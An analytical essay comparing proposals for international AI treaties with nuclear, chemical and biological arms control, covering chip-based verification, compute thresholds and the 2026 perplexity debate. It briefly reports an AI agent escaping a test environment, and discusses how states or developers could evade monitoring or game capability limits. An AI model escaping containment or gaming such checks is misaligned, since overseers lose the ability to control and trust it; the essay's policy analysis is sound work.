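Commercial secrecy already creates the same problem for outside evaluations of AI companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement,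 just as governments have to trust the IAEA's confidential findings. They might trust an international inspectorate in this way, but the IAEA took decades to earn that trust.

### How AI compares with other dual-use technology

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. When outsiders can't tell the uses apart, they need more intrusive monitoring. When use is widespread, inspectors are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the treaty.

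Vaynman and Volpe call technologies that do badly on both measures a "dead zone", where states have almost never reached an agreement. Drones and cyber weapons are in this zone. Nuclear technology is outside it. Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without exposing the rest of their industry.

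The table applies the two measures to the three kinds of weapon and to AI.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | With difficulty | In a few industries | Intensive |
| Chemical | With difficulty | Throughout industry | Light |
| Biological | Hardly at all | Widely in medicine, farming and research | None |
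| AI | Hardly at all | Almost everywhere | None |

The chemical case doesn't fit the theory well, because chemistry is part of almost every industry and the CWC has inspectors anyway. Its members may have accepted inspections because few armies still wanted chemical weapons, so there was less to fear from a deal. The inspections are also limited, with most plants facing about a 3% chance of a visit each year. Wide use of a technology may therefore limit how thorough inspections can be without making them impossible.

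AI as a whole seems harder to control by treaty than chemistry. The same model can draft a contract or help plan a military operation, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. But a treaty could control only the largest training runs, which a small number of companies carry out, just as the NPT controls enrichment but not electricity.

### An "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal of this kind is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far more capable than people. The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their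 models. Companies would first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries would then make those parts law.

This agency would be much more powerful than the real IAEA, which checks a state's nuclear material but cannot tell the state how to use a declared reactor or how well to guard it. It would be closer to a national nuclear regulator with authority over every country. The IAEA grew slowly, and began searching seriously for undeclared plants only after the failure in Iraq.

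Later studies have looked at how such an agency could check anything. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method based on records kept by the chips:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a log of the training data and settings.
3. Inspectors read the snapshots from a random sample of chips.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the log really produces those snapshots.

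*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six layers of checks. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several layers at once. But most of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on the human layers.

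The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and make states declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A limit that low would leave a wide safety margin, but inspectors would have to deal with many universities and small companies.

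In 2026 the heads of two leading companies called for outside checks. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most capable AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed for legislation. They include audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. National laws like these would not bind other countries, but a treaty would need them to reach private companies.

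### Are AI chips like fissile material?

Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them, as they count nuclear fuel assemblies, instead of weighing them, as they weigh nuclear material in powder form.

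A large training run also needs a large site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. To complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need

**10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips**

They would use as much electricity as a small town, and both the buildings and the power lines would show up on satellite images.

If inspectors knew where all the chips were, they could catch such a run by checking only a few of them. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to read the records of only 72 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 32,000, according to the formula the IAEA uses for sampling containers. This assumes that nobody can fake the records and that the country has declared every chip.

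The second assumption is already doubtful. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 32,000 chips are equivalent to one significant quantity, the central estimate is more than four significant quantities. The chips probably went to many buyers, so no one necessarily had a secret cluster of that size. But inspectors who began counting now would start with a large gap in their accounts, as inspectors did in Iraq.

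AI chips also differ from fissile material in deeper ways. Governments and a few licensed companies hold nearly all highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, whereas businesses buy AI chips to run chatbots, search for medicines and recommend videos. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. A bomb uses up its fissile material, but a developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes and reuse the chips for the next one. Once somebody has published or stolen a model, counting chips can limit how many copies run at once but cannot undo the publication or theft.

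### What chip export controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links and legally sold the modified chips in China until a stricter rule took effect a year later. Chemists had exploited the same weakness in the CWC's list by slightly altering a Novichok agent to produce one that the list did not cover.

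In their present form, these controls are not a model for a treaty, because they aim to keep one country behind and offer it nothing for accepting inspection. Policy has also shifted with trade negotiations. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. This gave the American government a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to control.

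The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a better precedent, because its members sell reactors only to buyers that accept IAEA safeguards. Chip suppliers could similarly sell large quantities only to data centres that accept monitoring. This would give buyers a reason to join, but the suppliers' leverage would fade as China learned to make better chips itself. Nuclear suppliers had little leverage over North Korea for the same reason.

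### How quickly a training limit ages

The IAEA can keep its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, because nobody discovers each year how to make a bomb with a third of the material. AI developers do make progress of that kind. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 27 times fewer in three years:

**10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24**

At that point, about 1,200 H100s, instead of 32,000, could train it in 90 days. A treaty that still banned only runs above 10^26 operations would not cover that run. Even if states had lowered the limit in time, inspectors looking for the smaller run among a million chips would have to sample about 1,900 chips instead of 72. After six years, the run would need only 44 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

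Tripling is close to the measured rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, but the uncertainty was large.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of the range) | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
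| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 5 months (fast end of the range) | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |

Progress may have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text they had not seen in training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Developers can also reduce this error by using more computing power, so the change does not give a new figure for efficiency. It is still a good reason not to plan on progress at the slow end of the range.

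The Novichok amendment took 20 months from proposal to entry into force. With training efficiency tripling every year, a limit on training compute would be more than six times too high by the end of such a procedure. States would do better to agree at the start that the limit falls automatically each year unless they vote to keep it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. That number does not fall automatically, but the European Commission can change it without a new law.

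But a falling limit on computing power would gradually reach hospitals, universities and small companies, so inspectors would have more sites to check each year. Such a limit can therefore gain time, probably several years, but unlike control of plutonium, it can't be permanent.

### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting what a model can do instead of the computing power used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each piece of a text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next. Researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text:

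**loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct next piece)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on this with a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

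Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

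There is strong evidence that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

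Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to look less capable than they are. A developer could game the test by, for example, leaving some kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching the same material later. Mowshowitz notes that different models divide text into different pieces, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI took its test data from its own code, so other companies could not use the same test unless OpenAI shared it or a trusted body held a new one.

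Much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss. A limit on perplexity would catch the part that comes from better pretraining. That is a good argument for a perplexity limit, but states would need to revise it often. If they set it 0.1 below today's loss, developers would take about four and a half years to reach it at the old pace, but less than eight months at the new one.

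Kaplan is right that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. But Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they might seem from their essays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A treaty that used several measures would be harder to game, but inspectors would have to see much more of what companies want to keep secret.

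### Six choices for a cap on training

Negotiators of a cap on frontier training would face several choices, including what to count. The weapons treaties suggest different answers to each.

| Choice | NPT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Nuclear material | Listed chemicals and certain plants | Nothing |
| Purpose or list | Fixed categories of material for safeguards | Purpose for the ban, lists for inspections | Purpose only |
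| Access on demand | Special inspections, hardly ever used | Challenge inspections, never used | None without the Security Council |
| One tier or two | Two | One | One |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | 90 days | Three months |
| Who punishes | Security Council | Members can suspend rights; Security Council | Security Council |

The NPT is the best guide to counting. A cap should cover all the computing power that goes into a model, including what reinforcement learning uses, so that developers gain nothing by moving work between stages. Capability tests could then show whether the cap needs to fall faster.

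A ban based only on purpose would fail for AI, but for a different reason than in biology. A developer's purpose is usually commercial and legal, and the danger may be unintended. Combining a numerical threshold with a general rule, as the CWC does, would work better. The threshold would guide inspections, and the rule would prohibit splitting up or disguising a training run to stay below it.

Inspections on demand have a poor record because asking for one amounts to an accusation. New START, the expired treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided this by giving each side up to 18 inspections a year, so requests were routine. A similar quota would suit an AI treaty, but inspectors would also need records they could check afterwards. A developer could stop a training run and delete the files in minutes, and a challenge inspection gives the accused state more than four days. Anthropic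 says it plans to host outside evaluators permanently, which is more like the IAEA's cameras than occasional visits.

Countries would probably quarrel most over whether the treaty should have one tier of members or two. If the cap let American and Chinese companies keep the models they already had but stopped everyone else from catching up, it would repeat the NPT's unequal bargain and probably cause the same resentment. The same cap for everyone would be easier to defend, even though few countries could reach it. If the treaty did leave some countries ahead, they would have to offer the others something valuable, such as cheap access to their models.

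Three months' notice of withdrawal would be dangerously short for an AI treaty. A state could build up chips legally, announce its withdrawal and finish a large training run within about three months of the withdrawal taking effect. North Korea showed how a state can use the notice period to bargain. A year's notice, as in the TPNW, would give other governments more time to respond. Suppliers could also cut off new chips to a state that left. This threat might work better than demanding the return of nuclear equipment, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and the state would soon need more.

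Punishment is the hardest part of an AI treaty to design. All three treaties ultimately rely on the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries whose AI developers matter most, can each veto action against themselves. Automatic penalties, like the snapback of sanctions on Iran, could work against smaller states if chip suppliers carried them out. But if the United States or China broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. A treaty between them would therefore resemble the Cold War arms agreements more than the NPT, and would need monitoring good enough for each country to detect the other's violations before falling far behind.

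### The case against the analogy

The CWC already covers thousands of private plants through national law. This counts against the sceptics' argument that weapons treaties have little to teach about AI because private companies build it, whereas governments ran every major nuclear weapons programme and could decide to stop one. Private ownership may even help, since companies have employees who can resign and talk to journalists. A bigger problem is that a company can lobby its own government against inspections, as American drug companies' worries about the BWC protocol showed.

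A better objection is that AI changes quickly. Treaties can include automatic reductions, but negotiators would have to choose the formula before knowing which training methods would matter. A treaty written in 2023 might have capped pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that led to later gains.

Commercial value is an even greater obstacle. The great powers gave up chemical and biological weapons when their armed forces saw little use for them, and the NPT promised civil nuclear technology instead of restricting it. A cap on frontier training would restrict the AI industry's most valuable product. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Companies would lose far more from a cap that lasts for years than from a pause of a few days or weeks.

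Governments also see AI as important for their security. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating could therefore be so large that no amount of monitoring would make a deal hold. How large the gain seems depends on what governments believe. If they expect the winner of the race to control a superintelligent AI, the temptation to cheat is enormous. They would have much less reason to start a secret project if they expected that nobody could control such an AI, because the project would endanger their own country too. The weapons covered by the three treaties don't make decisions of their own, so in this respect an AI treaty could be easier to keep.

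AI also has had no disaster like Hiroshima that everyone remembers and wants to keep from happening again. Such shocks have helped arms control. Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the Salisbury poisonings got Novichok agents onto the CWC's list. But shocks are neither necessary nor sufficient. States agreed the BWC without a major biological attack to prompt it, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had the bomb. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also open the way to arms control between adversaries. Such openings are hard to predict and may be short, so the technical work on verification would have to be done beforehand.
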